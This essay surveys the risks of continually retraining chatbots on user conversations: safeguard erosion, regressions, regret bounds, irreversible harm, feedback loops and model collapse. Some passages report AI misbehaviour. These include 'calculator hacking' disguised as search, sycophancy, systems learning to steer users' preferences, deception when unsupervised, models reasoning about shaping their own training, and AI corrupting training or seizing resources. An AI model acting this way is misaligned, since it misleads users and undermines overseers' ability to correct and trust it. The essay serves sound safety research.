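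None of these experiments lasted for hundreds of releases, and many tiny updates can together move a model far from where it started. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. If each update has a KL divergence of 0.0001 from the previous version, 100 updates in unrelated directions add up to about 0.01, but 100 in the same direction add up to about 1. At one update every five hours, 100 updates take about three weeks. As with a drift alarm, a developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the one just before it.

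But keeping a retrained model close to the old one may not preserve the old model's factual knowledge, as the Wikipedia test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* showed.

### Can ordinary conversations weaken safeguards?

Training on harmless conversations could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because it rewards helpfulness and rarely shows the model when to refuse. Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful of two replies, probably because the most helpful answer to a harmful request, such as one for help planning a bank robbery, is usually also the most harmful. Chatbots trained only to be helpful were also far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than those trained on both kinds of data.

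A typical conversation log is much closer to the helpfulness data. Most users ask for ordinary things, and those who receive a justified refusal may well complain. If a developer removes harmful conversations from the log for safety, the remaining data contain even fewer examples of proper refusals. Repeated training on such a log could gradually weaken safeguards even if no user is trying to weaken them.

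Bai and colleagues compared models trained on different data, so they didn't test this gradual process, in which a deployed chatbot starts with safeguards that later training may or may not erode. They also found that larger reward models were less sensitive to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Keeping a modest number of refusals in every training run may therefore be enough to preserve the safeguards, much as a few corrected labels changed how WildReward scored refusals.

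### Replay

Adding refusals to every training run is one use of replay, which means mixing older examples into new training data to limit forgetting. If ρ is the share of old examples, training minimises roughly

(1 − ρ) × loss on new examples + ρ × loss on old examples.

Setting ρ to 0 removes the penalty for forgetting, while a large ρ makes the model learn new tasks more slowly. A developer can also choose old examples that cover what the new log lacks, such as tax questions in October or requests in languages that few current users speak.

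*WeSearch* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent retrains WeChat Search, the search engine in its messaging app. Each round starts from the previous version and trains it on a mixture of new searches, users' reactions and a selected pool of older high-quality examples. The recent data cover new topics and habits, while the older data preserve knowledge about rare searches. The system finds articles and doesn't write answers, so it is only a partial guide to chatbots.

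Tencent usually updated the previous model once a month. The new system allows weekly updates, or daily ones when needed. It also makes new articles searchable within minutes without changing the weights, so it can find news without waiting for retraining. In a month-long test on all traffic, the number of articles clicked per user rose by 2.27%. But Tencent had changed the whole search system, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare weekly with monthly updates or measure how much the older examples helped.

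Replay is harder for a chatbot. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* points out that the old data may no longer be available. Users may have deleted their conversations, and a company that builds on someone else's model may never have had that model's original training data. Some old answers will also be wrong by now. A developer can partly avoid both problems by keeping a small set of requests written by staff, having a trusted earlier version of the model answer them, and checking any facts that might have changed.

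### Did GPT-4 get worse?

The best-known study of regressions between versions shows how difficult they are to interpret. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought this result to a wide audience.

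The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They argued that neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and that only the usual guess had changed. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pretraining, from its behaviour, which later training can change easily.

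Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so its accuracy on the balanced test was little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The two sets of results are compatible because the teams tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise as composite. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have been right on about 70% of these composites. It could probably spot many of the easy ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out.

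Much of the decline came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. Chen and colleagues had asked it to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, but the June version's averaged 4, the length of "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller difference. GPT-4 also improved on some tasks, including questions that required combining several facts.

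A user may not care whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changes in behaviour can break products, because developers build software around how a particular version responds. For example, the June GPT-4 added extra text around its code more often, so a program that tried to run the whole response would fail even if the code was correct. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it updated the models, so we can't tell from the study whether training on users' conversations caused any of these changes.

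Some regressions appear too gradually to look alarming in any one release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and similar creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not seem especially worrying at the time. After GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit had spread to other responses.

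OpenAI found the cause of the problem after GPT-5.5 had started training, so that model had the problem too. If a developer retrains weekly but takes months to diagnose a fault, many versions will have it. Once the developer has found the cause, it can release a fix within a week because it retrains so often.

### Testing new versions on recent conversations

Recent conversations can help a developer catch regressions even if the developer never trains on them. Williams and colleagues had a new model rewrite the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat. A second model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and Williams and colleagues used the resulting rates to predict how often each kind would occur after release. OpenAI piloted this check on recent GPT-5.2 traffic before releasing GPT-5.4.

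*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It reports that the typical prediction of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour actually occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical prediction might be 15 or 6.7. Where rates of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

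For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage for their method over simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their method gave better predictions for 11 of the 20 behaviours and worse ones for nine. It was more useful for the behaviours that changed most, which are also the ones a developer most needs to know about.

Williams and colleagues' largest error in predicting GPT-5.4's behavior concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the test system differed from the real one. When they corrected for such differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5, so changes in users' requests between the two models affected the predictions fairly little. They warn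 that this might not hold after a major new feature is released.

The method works less well for very frequent updates, because detecting small changes in rare behaviours requires very large samples. Suppose a harmful behaviour rises from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 replies. With 400,000 replies from each version, a developer would expect 40 cases and 60 cases. The difference of 20 is twice its standard deviation, √(40 + 60) = 10, so the developer would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. If the rate rose only from 10 to 11, the developer would need 8.4 million replies from each version to meet the same standard.

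Five such 10% increases in a row would raise the rate by 61%, so here too the developer needs to compare the new version with one from several weeks earlier. Even then, the developer will find only misbehaviour that someone has thought to measure or that an automated search can detect. OpenAI's older tests, for instance, missed the excessive flattery that led the company to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

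### Frequent releases without constant learning

Developers can also release new versions often without having the model learn continuously from users. AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this distinction in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. As companies run reinforcement learning for longer, they can take a copy of the model partway through, give it preference and safety training, and release it. These releases may look to users like a model that keeps learning, but its new skills may come entirely from training on problems with checkable answers.

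Lambert thinks a model that learns from its own failures as people do would need a breakthrough that nobody can predict. Cursor has shown that a company can use data from its users to update a model several times a day. But its model, Composer, learns from averages over billions of tokens, so a programmer can't expect a correction made in the morning to carry over to that afternoon's version.

Lambert also doubts that such learning is desirable. He compares it to TikTok's feed, which can identify a person's interests within minutes, and worries about a more capable system doing the same in private conversations for a company's benefit. He would rather have chatbots remember past corrections without changing their weights, or have people run personal models on their own devices. A developer who releases copies of a shared chatbot from a longer training run at least has time to repeat the safety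 training before each release, which a five-hour cycle hardly allows.

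## When would constant retraining be enough in principle?

Constant retraining would be enough if a few mistakes by a chatbot could never matter much and training reliably corrected its mistakes. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* relies on both conditions. If they hold, developers can train the system on the decisions it actually faces, without having to anticipate the difficult ones.

Christiano assumes low stakes to set distributional shift aside and work on what he expects to be the main difficulty, finding a good enough objective to train on. He doesn't claim that stakes are low in reality, so a chatbot developer has to ask how far the assumption holds.

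### Regret bounds

The argument borrows from online learning, the study of algorithms that make decisions one at a time and adjust after observing the loss, such as an error, from each. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) defines an algorithm's regret as its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. If a constantly updated model makes 120 errors over 1,000 requests, and the best single set of weights, chosen afterwards, would have made 100, the regret is 20 errors.

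For some problems, regret provably grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. Online gradient descent, a standard method, adjusts the weights after each example in the direction that would have reduced the loss on it. If η sets the size of the adjustments, the usual proof limits regret after *T* decisions to

*D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2,

where *D* is the greatest distance between two permitted settings of the weights and *G* is the steepest slope of the loss. Small adjustments make the first term large, because the model takes a long time to reach a good setting. Large adjustments make the second term large, because the model overreacts to each example. The best compromise is η = *D*/(*G*√*T*), which gives a limit of *GD*√*T*, the rate in *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010). If *GD* is 1, regret is at most 100 after 10,000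 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and at most 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per decision.

These results hold only if there is a limit on the loss from any one decision. Otherwise, as Hazan explains, later losses could be so small compared with the first that the algorithm would never recover from a bad start.

Christiano aims for a similar guarantee. He compares the system with an equally capable one that is aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what people want, and asks for a total shortfall of no more than about ρ*k*√*T*. Here ρ is the most that any single output can matter, and *k* is the number of decisions that pass before training on one of them takes effect. He values each output by what would happen if the system were aligned from then on. If *U*[*t*] is that value, *y*[*t*] is the actual output and *y**[*t*] is the aligned system's output, then

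total shortfall = sum over all *t* of (*U*[*t*](*y**[*t*]) − *U*[*t*](*y*[*t*])).

Each term includes the lasting consequences of one mistake, so training that reduces mistakes one at a time also improves the long-run outcome. If a mistake does irreversible harm, ρ is large, and the limit on the shortfall, even if it holds, is too high to be reassuring.

Low regret also means less when the right answers change. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive halfway through the year. Any fixed answer about who runs it is wrong for half the year, so a chatbot that gives the old name all year does as well as the best fixed answer and has no regret. Christiano thinks similar methods can handle a standard that changes over time, but such guarantees generally get weaker the more it changes. Covariate shift is less of a problem because one model can be good at both old and new requests.

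### The cost of one shift

Suppose one million requests a day start to arrive in a new style, and the model's error rate on them is 10 percentage points higher than usual. The model then gives 100,000 extra bad answers a day. If the shift begins just after a release and the next version corrects it completely, users get 700,000 extra bad answers with weekly retraining, compared with about 21,000 with a five-hour cycle like Cursor's.

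If the bad answers are clumsy emails, either number may be tolerable. The table shows what happens if one bad answer in a million is catastrophic, assuming catastrophes are independent.

| | Weekly retraining | Five-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bad answers per shift | 700,000 | 21,000 |
| Expected catastrophes per shift | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Chance of at least one per shift | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one in 12 shifts | Over 99.9% | 22% |

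Faster retraining cuts the expected number of catastrophes by a factor of about 34, but with one such shift a month, the risk over a year is still substantial. The total harm also keeps growing as long as new shifts occur, even if the model recovers from each one.

Ordinary errors may be a bigger danger than the shift. If the model gets 5% of a million daily requests wrong even without any shift, and one in a million of those errors is catastrophic, a catastrophe will happen every 20 days on average, however often the developer retrains. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the more extreme example of a system that decides to start killing people once in every quadrillion decisions. Its average performance would look excellent, and the fatal decision would probably never come up in training, but with enough use the system would eventually make it,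 even if the inputs never changed.

### Accurate rewards that arrive in time

The argument assumes a perfect objective, so that the reward signal reflects the true value of each output. Users' approval is at best a rough substitute. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what imperfect training costs. They outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe, partly by continuing to train it while it is in use. One version of their regret bound has a second term:

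ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*,

where ε′ is the share of outputs that may still be wrong after training has succeeded. If ρ and *k* are 1 and ε′ is 1%, both terms equal 100 after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the first is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. More frequent retraining lowers *k*, which affects only the first term. In the example above, an error of one percentage point that training never corrects would produce 3.65 million bad answers a year, as many as five of the shifts under weekly retraining.

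Small errors can also add up to something serious. Christiano warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. Retraining would not stop this, because nobody could tell which decisions to penalize.

Even an accurate reward helps little if it arrives too late. Suppose 1,000 people a day describe a mole to a chatbot, and it wrongly tells 100 of them that they needn't see a doctor. Most thank it and leave. If the developer discovers the mistake only after six months, when some of them have been diagnosed with cancer, about 18,000 people will have received the bad advice. Retraining every five hours instead of every week would spare fewer than 700 of them. The developer would do better to pay doctors to review a sample of each day's answers.

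Expert review relies on a prediction of the outcome instead of the actual outcome, and the prediction may be wrong. Christiano illustrated the choice to Filan with the example of an AI system that writes someone's emails. The person could judge an email to a friend before it goes out, after the friend replies, or after three years of friendship. Waiting makes it easier to see what worked, but he thinks it also gives the system more opportunity to manipulate the measure of success.

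### Can the model learn the correction?

The proof for gradient descent requires a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl, where going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural networks have much more complicated losses, and Christiano acknowledges that he can't prove the bound for them. He expects something similar to hold in practice, and wrote in 2021 that all the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

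He also argues that if gradient descent can't find the best weights, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike. That is a reasonable reply given his aim of showing that alignment adds no special difficulty, but it doesn't help a user who gets a wrong answer because the model failed to learn the right one.

Regret covers older-style requests as well as new ones, so forgetting adds to a retrained model's regret. If a correction for the new style raised the error rate on nine million older-style requests a day by just over one percentage point, it would cause more errors than it fixed.

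### Harm that retraining can't undo

Suppose a suicidal user writes in slang that the model has rarely seen, and the model treats the message as a joke. A version released five hours later may recognise the slang, which helps the next person but not the first. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about self-driving cars, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The paper notes that nearly all of learning theory assumes a system can recover from any error.

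Their simplest example is a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"), and nothing indicates which is which. Trial and error can't help, because the first choice is permanent. Some definitions of regret obscure this problem because they measure only how well a system acts in the situations it reaches. Once it is in Hell, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as performing optimally.

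An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), sets the stricter goal of making the total probability of catastrophe approach zero, not just the average probability per decision. It also points out that people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. With a five-hour cycle in the example above, there would be about one catastrophe for every 48 shifts. Unless the developer looked for near misses, the log might contain no warning before a catastrophe happened.

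They propose that the system ask a human mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under certain conditions, it can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. The mentor's choices must be simple enough to learn, and a choice that is right in one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones. Without some such restriction, a system may have to keep asking constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. A chatbot could hand the suicidal user over to a trained counsellor, whose reply would also give the developer a good training example. But this works only if the system detects that the message is unfamiliar, and slang that looks like an ordinary joke might not trigger a handover.

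The developer of an agent that spends money can limit the harm directly by capping the price of each purchase. Suppose a company's shopping agents make 20,000 purchases a day and a new scam fools them 1% of the time. If each purchase can cost up to $20,000, the company could lose up to $833,000 in five hours. With a cap of $50, it could lose at most $70,000 in a week, which it could probably afford to refund. The cap lowers ρ by a factor of 400, while retraining every five hours instead of every week lowers *k* by a factor of only about 34.

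Buhl and colleagues also try to lower the stakes. Their agent works in an offline data centre that its developers reset after each run, and they argue that sabotaging the research should take many bad actions. They acknowledge that the argument fails where a few errors can cause great harm, because the developer cannot then rely on training during use. One of their ideas for such cases is to apply similar training to actions the agent is considering, before it takes any.

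### The first real chance to do serious harm

Critics of relying on retraining worry most about a shift in what a model can do. A model may behave well for years while it has little power and people check its work, then gain access to something that lets it do enormous damage. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* focuses on the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Earlier conversation logs would contain no real example of that situation, and a failure might leave nobody able to retrain the model.

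A model might also behave differently because it can tell that nobody is supervising it. *Generalization and caution agenda* treats the move from supervised to unsupervised situations as a distributional shift, and as the one that would trigger deceptive behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), written for the AI safety company Apollo Research, reports that models have already reasoned, unprompted, about how their actions in training will shape future models.

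Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, and he doesn't claim that retraining would solve this problem. He divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and starts with the first because he can define it precisely. He also expects a good objective to help with catastrophes, since developers need some definition of bad behaviour to test for it. He told Filan that he would rather make an assumption about the environment than assume that part of an algorithm works, because researchers tend to leave the hardest work to the part they assume works.

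These are good reasons for a researcher to begin with low-stakes settings, but they don't show that any particular chatbot is low-stakes. A developer would have to check whether it is, and check again whenever the model gained a new power, such as access to users' bank accounts.

When the stakes are high, developers need to get the model's behaviour right in advance. The essay on first critical tries notes that people sometimes manage this with complex technology, as with the moon landing, by learning from similar situations with lower stakes. The concern is that developers may not be able to practise this way with AI.

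*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested an extra stage of training, before post-training, that is meant to prepare a model by giving it good motivations. The method helped under favourable conditions, but its effects carried over inconsistently to behaviours the researchers couldn't demonstrate directly. Small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what the model had learned. The main experiments used one fairly simple setting and mostly a single run per condition, so other versions of the method may work better. If the result holds more widely, constant retraining could undo this preparation, since any new batch of conversations might contain conflicting examples.

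## What happens when a model learns from conversations it has shaped?

A chatbot's answers affect what its users ask for next, so a model that trains on its own conversations learns partly from the effects of its earlier answers. It can settle on behaviour that looks right in every new log, even if users would have been happier with something else. The usual regret bounds don't rule this out, because they don't account for the requests that a different model would have attracted.

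### Where repeated retraining leads

Perdomo and colleagues call the basic procedure repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the developer collects data from D(θ), the distribution that the current weights θ produce, then deploys the weights with the lowest average loss on those data.

Suppose θ is the length of a chatbot's answers in hundreds of words, and each new version matches the average length that users currently prefer. If the chatbot had no influence, they would prefer a length of μ. But people get used to what they receive, and answers of length θ raise their preferred length by εθ. Then

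θ(next) = μ + εθ.

With μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a chatbot that starts with 100-word answers moves to 150 words, then 175, then 187.5, and approaches 200. With ε = 1.2, its answers go from 100 words to 220, then 364, then 537, and keep getting longer.

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. In this example it is μ/(1 − ε), which is 2 when ε = 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining also converges to a single stable point in more complicated cases if

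ε < γ/β.

The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the weights move by a distance *d*, the data distribution moves by at most ε*d*. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one into the other.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the weights change. A larger γ means a steeper bowl, so the data determine the best weights more firmly.
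- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the answer-length example with squared error, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if ε < 1.

Like the proof for gradient descent, the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so it guarantees nothing about a chatbot. Retraining can also alternate forever between different recommendations. If a chatbot sends everyone to the quieter of two cafés, that café becomes the busier one, and the next version sends everyone to the other.

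*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) also compares theoretical results for releasing a model after every update and for collecting more data between releases. Frequent releases work well when the model has little influence on its data. When its influence is stronger, less frequent releases converge faster, because each version learns more from the current data before its release changes that data.

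### A stable model can be a bad one

Once the chatbot's answers have reached 200 words, every new log shows users preferring 200 words. Yet they would have been content with 100, and they now spend twice as long reading. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The developer would discover the problem only by giving some users shorter answers for long enough to change their habits.

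Perdomo and colleagues also define an optimal point, the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces itself. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the model's forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 2.5 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the forecast.

| | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
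|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal model | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model, which is optimal only in having the lowest possible loss, gives a forecast that is ten points too high. The forecast also makes the coin more predictable, and that lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering the loss "steering", as opposed to "learning", which fits the model to the data as they are. Repeated risk minimisation doesn't optimise for steering, because each round treats the current data as fixed.

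### Making users easier to predict

Systems trained by other methods can learn to steer even when their developers don't intend it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. This can be a system's purpose, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake. But a news recommender trained to predict clicks can also become more accurate by driving away readers with unusual tastes. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback could similarly change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

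In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The training rewarded only the current round, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with simple training methods it almost always did.

The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that had cooperated in the previous round had a higher score in the current one, so selection favoured agents that acted to raise their future scores. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sometimes produced cooperation without this selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

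Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. With the selection step, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests changed faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60%, recommenders trained with selection changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The simulated audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

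One attempt to remove the incentive was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

The researchers built these effects into the simulated readers, so the experiment can't show how easily real people change. But its selection step resembles how companies choose between versions of a chatbot. Meta, for example, compared versions of its AI characters by how much people used them over seven days. A version that changed people's tastes early in such a test, making them easier to please later, would have an advantage even if its training had rewarded only single replies.

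People and models seem to influence each other in real conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) examined sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy, in people and models. When people talked with models, sycophancy on either side tended to increase it on the other. When another model played the user, a sycophantic model still made the simulated user more sycophantic, but a sycophantic simulated user made the model less so. Developers who test for feedback loops with simulated users could therefore miss them.

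### Did new versions of ChatGPT narrow what people discussed?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots and their users could reinforce one another's beliefs until a whole population becomes confident of something false. Suppose many users half believe a rumour and mention it to a chatbot. Once retrained on these conversations, the chatbot repeats the rumour, and each user takes this as independent confirmation. The users then express more confidence in their next conversations, and the chatbot learns that confidence when it is retrained again.

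In their mathematical model, one chatbot and *N* − 1 users each gather evidence about an unknown number. The chatbot gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and users give the chatbot's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as they place in their own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The weights probably depend on the size of the group, so lock-in is not necessarily almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users. If the chatbot averages its users' opinions, for example, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

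Qiu and colleagues also used a small OpenAI model to simulate 100 people. These people repeatedly consulted an "authority", which had learned its views from them, and their opinions moved towards an extreme on all four topics tested. But they received no new evidence, whereas real people read the news and argue with friends.

The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat. They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from its conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. A set of conversations counted as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it were usually far apart in the tree. The researchers focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, and tested whether the trend in diversity turned downwards when WildChat switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

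Qiu and colleagues found that, on their main measure, the diversity of value-laden concepts in conversations fell at all three switches to a new model version with enough data to test. The result for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 was fragile, because only two of six measures of diversity showed a significant fall. Over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

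Even a clear fall in diversity wouldn't establish that a feedback loop caused it. Qiu and colleagues assume that each new version had learned from conversations like those in WildChat, but they have no direct evidence about its training data. A version that was better at one task could attract more requests for that task without changing anyone's beliefs. The measure also doesn't capture what people think about a topic, so one user arguing for the death penalty and another arguing against it contribute the same concept.

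Something other than the model may also have changed at the same time. One reason to suspect this is that *Show or Tell?* found that requests to an unchanged GPT-3.5 became less varied. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity fell and call their evidence preliminary.

Newer work on the same logs gives some reason to doubt that users are becoming alike. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that people settle on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five conversations. But these phrasings differed between users, who grew no more similar with experience. People also kept bringing new kinds of tasks. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. Zhu and colleagues measured wording and tasks, not moral or political views, so their results don't refute the lock-in hypothesis.

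A chatbot company could properly test whether retraining on recent conversations changes what users discuss. It could randomly assign users to two versions of a model, only one of which had trained on those conversations, and compare what the two groups discussed over several months.

### Can retraining recover what users wanted?

Hardt (2026) offers a more optimistic theory in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, in which even a weak outside influence on the data can eventually outweigh the model's own. He considers outcomes that depend partly on the model and partly on a "stable signal", which is something the model can't affect, such as the quality of a video. In one example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the model's own ranking and 10% on the item's quality. He proves that, with suitable controls, a repeatedly retrained model will still end up ranking items by quality.

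One control is a penalty on large predictions. If *f* is the model's current prediction for an item, *s* is the stable signal, *b* is the strength of the model's influence and δ is the size of the penalty, then

*f*(next) = (*s* + *b* × *f*)/(1 + δ).

Without the penalty, this is the same equation as in the answer-length example, and it diverges when *b* = 1.2. With δ = 0.5, each round reduces the prediction's distance from its stable point by a fifth, because 1.2/1.5 = 0.8.

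Suppose video A has a quality of 2 and video B a quality of 1, but the first model predicts scores of 0 for A and 10 for B. With the penalty, B's lead shrinks every round. B still leads 5.08 to 4.92 after six rounds, but A leads 5.27 to 4.73 after seven. The predictions settle at 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B, which are too high but in the right order. Without the penalty, B's lead would grow forever.

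A second control rescales the predictions to a standard size after every round. In the 90/10 example, Hardt's bound on the remaining error then falls by at least a tenth per round, and so by a factor of ten within 22 rounds. That would take about five months with weekly retraining, or less than five days with five-hour cycles if users reacted to each version immediately.

Developers may even be able to undo the model's influence. In the answer-length example, the first three versions write 100, 150 and 175 words. The second change is half the first, so ε must be 0.5, and the length users originally wanted must be 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 100 words. This works only if nothing else changes users' tastes. If new users arrive who want longer answers, the developer can't separate their effect from the model's.

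The ranking is also guaranteed to be correct only if the model influences every item equally. Suppose *b* is 1.2 for video B but only 0.2 for video A. With δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 3.3 for B and 1.5 for A, so the model permanently ranks the worse video higher. A penalty above 1.2 would restore the right order, but to choose it, the developer would have to know how strong the influence was. Some of a chatbot's habits may well be more self-reinforcing than others.

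A stable signal can still be a bad one. If users have always preferred confident answers to accurate ones, retraining will teach the model that preference just as reliably. The theorems also assume that users' responses follow a fairly simple formula, and the main results assume unlimited data in each round.

Without a penalty, Hardt's model and Qiu and colleagues' model both become unstable when feedback passes a threshold, so Hardt's result doesn't necessarily contradict the lock-in hypothesis. In Hardt's model, the developer can use the penalty to weaken the feedback. The users in Qiu and colleagues' model have no such protection, because they don't realise that the chatbot is repeating their own opinions.

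### Training on a model's own text

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mixture of real text and text from the previous version. If a share λ of the data comes from the previous version, the new model's error is λ times the old one's. With 10% real data, λ is 0.9 and the error falls by more than half in seven rounds. The error still approaches zero if the share of real data shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on are not.

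These results are theorems with no experiments, and they leave out sampling error, the main cause of trouble in practice. With no real data, λ is 1 and Hardt's model doesn't change. But a real model trains on a limited sample, which can miss rare things entirely. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses an unusual but correct method. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If the sample misses the method, the next model will rarely use it, and later samples will be even less likely to include it.

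Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, an idea Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises their findings that errors first build up and move the model away from the original data, and that rare events later disappear for good.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many such experiments threw away the old data in each round. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of stories, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when new stories replaced old ones, but did as well as before or better when the stories accumulated.

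The result depended on keeping a fixed set of examples that later models couldn't alter, not only on having more data. Models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. The original stories didn't have to come from people, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

A simplified mathematical version in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. If the first round adds one unit of error, the totals after 100 rounds are:

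| Training data in each round | Total error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 100 |
| A growing amount of purely synthetic data | 5.2 |
| The original data and all synthetic data so far | 1.6 |

The last total never exceeds about 1.64, no matter how many rounds there are. The protection was less complete for images. Models that generated faces still got slowly worse as data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

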